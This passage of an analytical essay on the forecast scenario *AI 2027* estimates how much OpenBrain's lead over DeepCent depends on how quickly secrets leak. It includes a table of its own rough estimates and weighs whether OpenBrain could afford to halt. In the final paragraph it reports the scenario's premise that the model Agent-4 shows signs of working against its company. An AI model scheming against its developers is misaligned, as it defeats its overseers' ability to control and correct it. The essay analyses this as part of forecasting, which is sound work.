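Only *AI 2027* discusses secrets, and it doesn't show how the story would change if OpenBrain protected them better or worse. A rough calculation can fill that gap by keeping OpenBrain's position in August 2027 fixed and changing only how far behind DeepCent is. A lag of one week represents a follower that obtains almost everything OpenBrain discovers. Two months is the lag in the scenario. Six months is DeepCent's lag before the theft of Agent-2, and roughly the lag of OpenBrain's American competitors.

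The calculation uses Dean's speed-ups for OpenBrain and assumes that they grow smoothly between his dates and that software would improve 3x a year without AI. The last column shows the same calculation for a leader that has progressed at a steady eight times the ordinary pace, which is the pace at the start of Davidson and Houlden's median case.

| DeepCent's delay | Research it is missing, in months of work without AI | OpenBrain's software advantage | Advantage with a steady 8x speed-up |
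|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| Two months | 34 | 23x | 4x |
| Six months | 58 | about 200x | about 80x |

These figures are original calculations. They are probably too high for the longer delays because the calculation doesn't account for software getting harder to improve. The six-month row understates what perfect secrecy could achieve, since DeepCent was already receiving some secrets when it was six months behind.

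Lengthening the delay from two months to six makes OpenBrain's advantage more than eight times as large. Keeping the two-month delay but replacing the scenario's fast explosion with a steady 8x speed-up makes the advantage about a fifth as large. So in this example, the assumption about leaks matters at least as much as the one about the speed of progress. Forecasters have spent far more effort on the speed.

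The delay also determines how long OpenBrain could stop without losing its lead. In September 2027, some of its researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and they ask for a halt. Others reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. The two endings of *AI 2027* branch from the decision whether to halt. If DeepCent had as many chips as OpenBrain and followed the same path, the time it needed to catch up with a halted OpenBrain would equal the delay. With a one-week delay, almost any halt would let DeepCent catch up. With a six-month delay, OpenBrain could halt for four months to investigate Agent-4 and still be two months ahead, the same lead it has in the published story.
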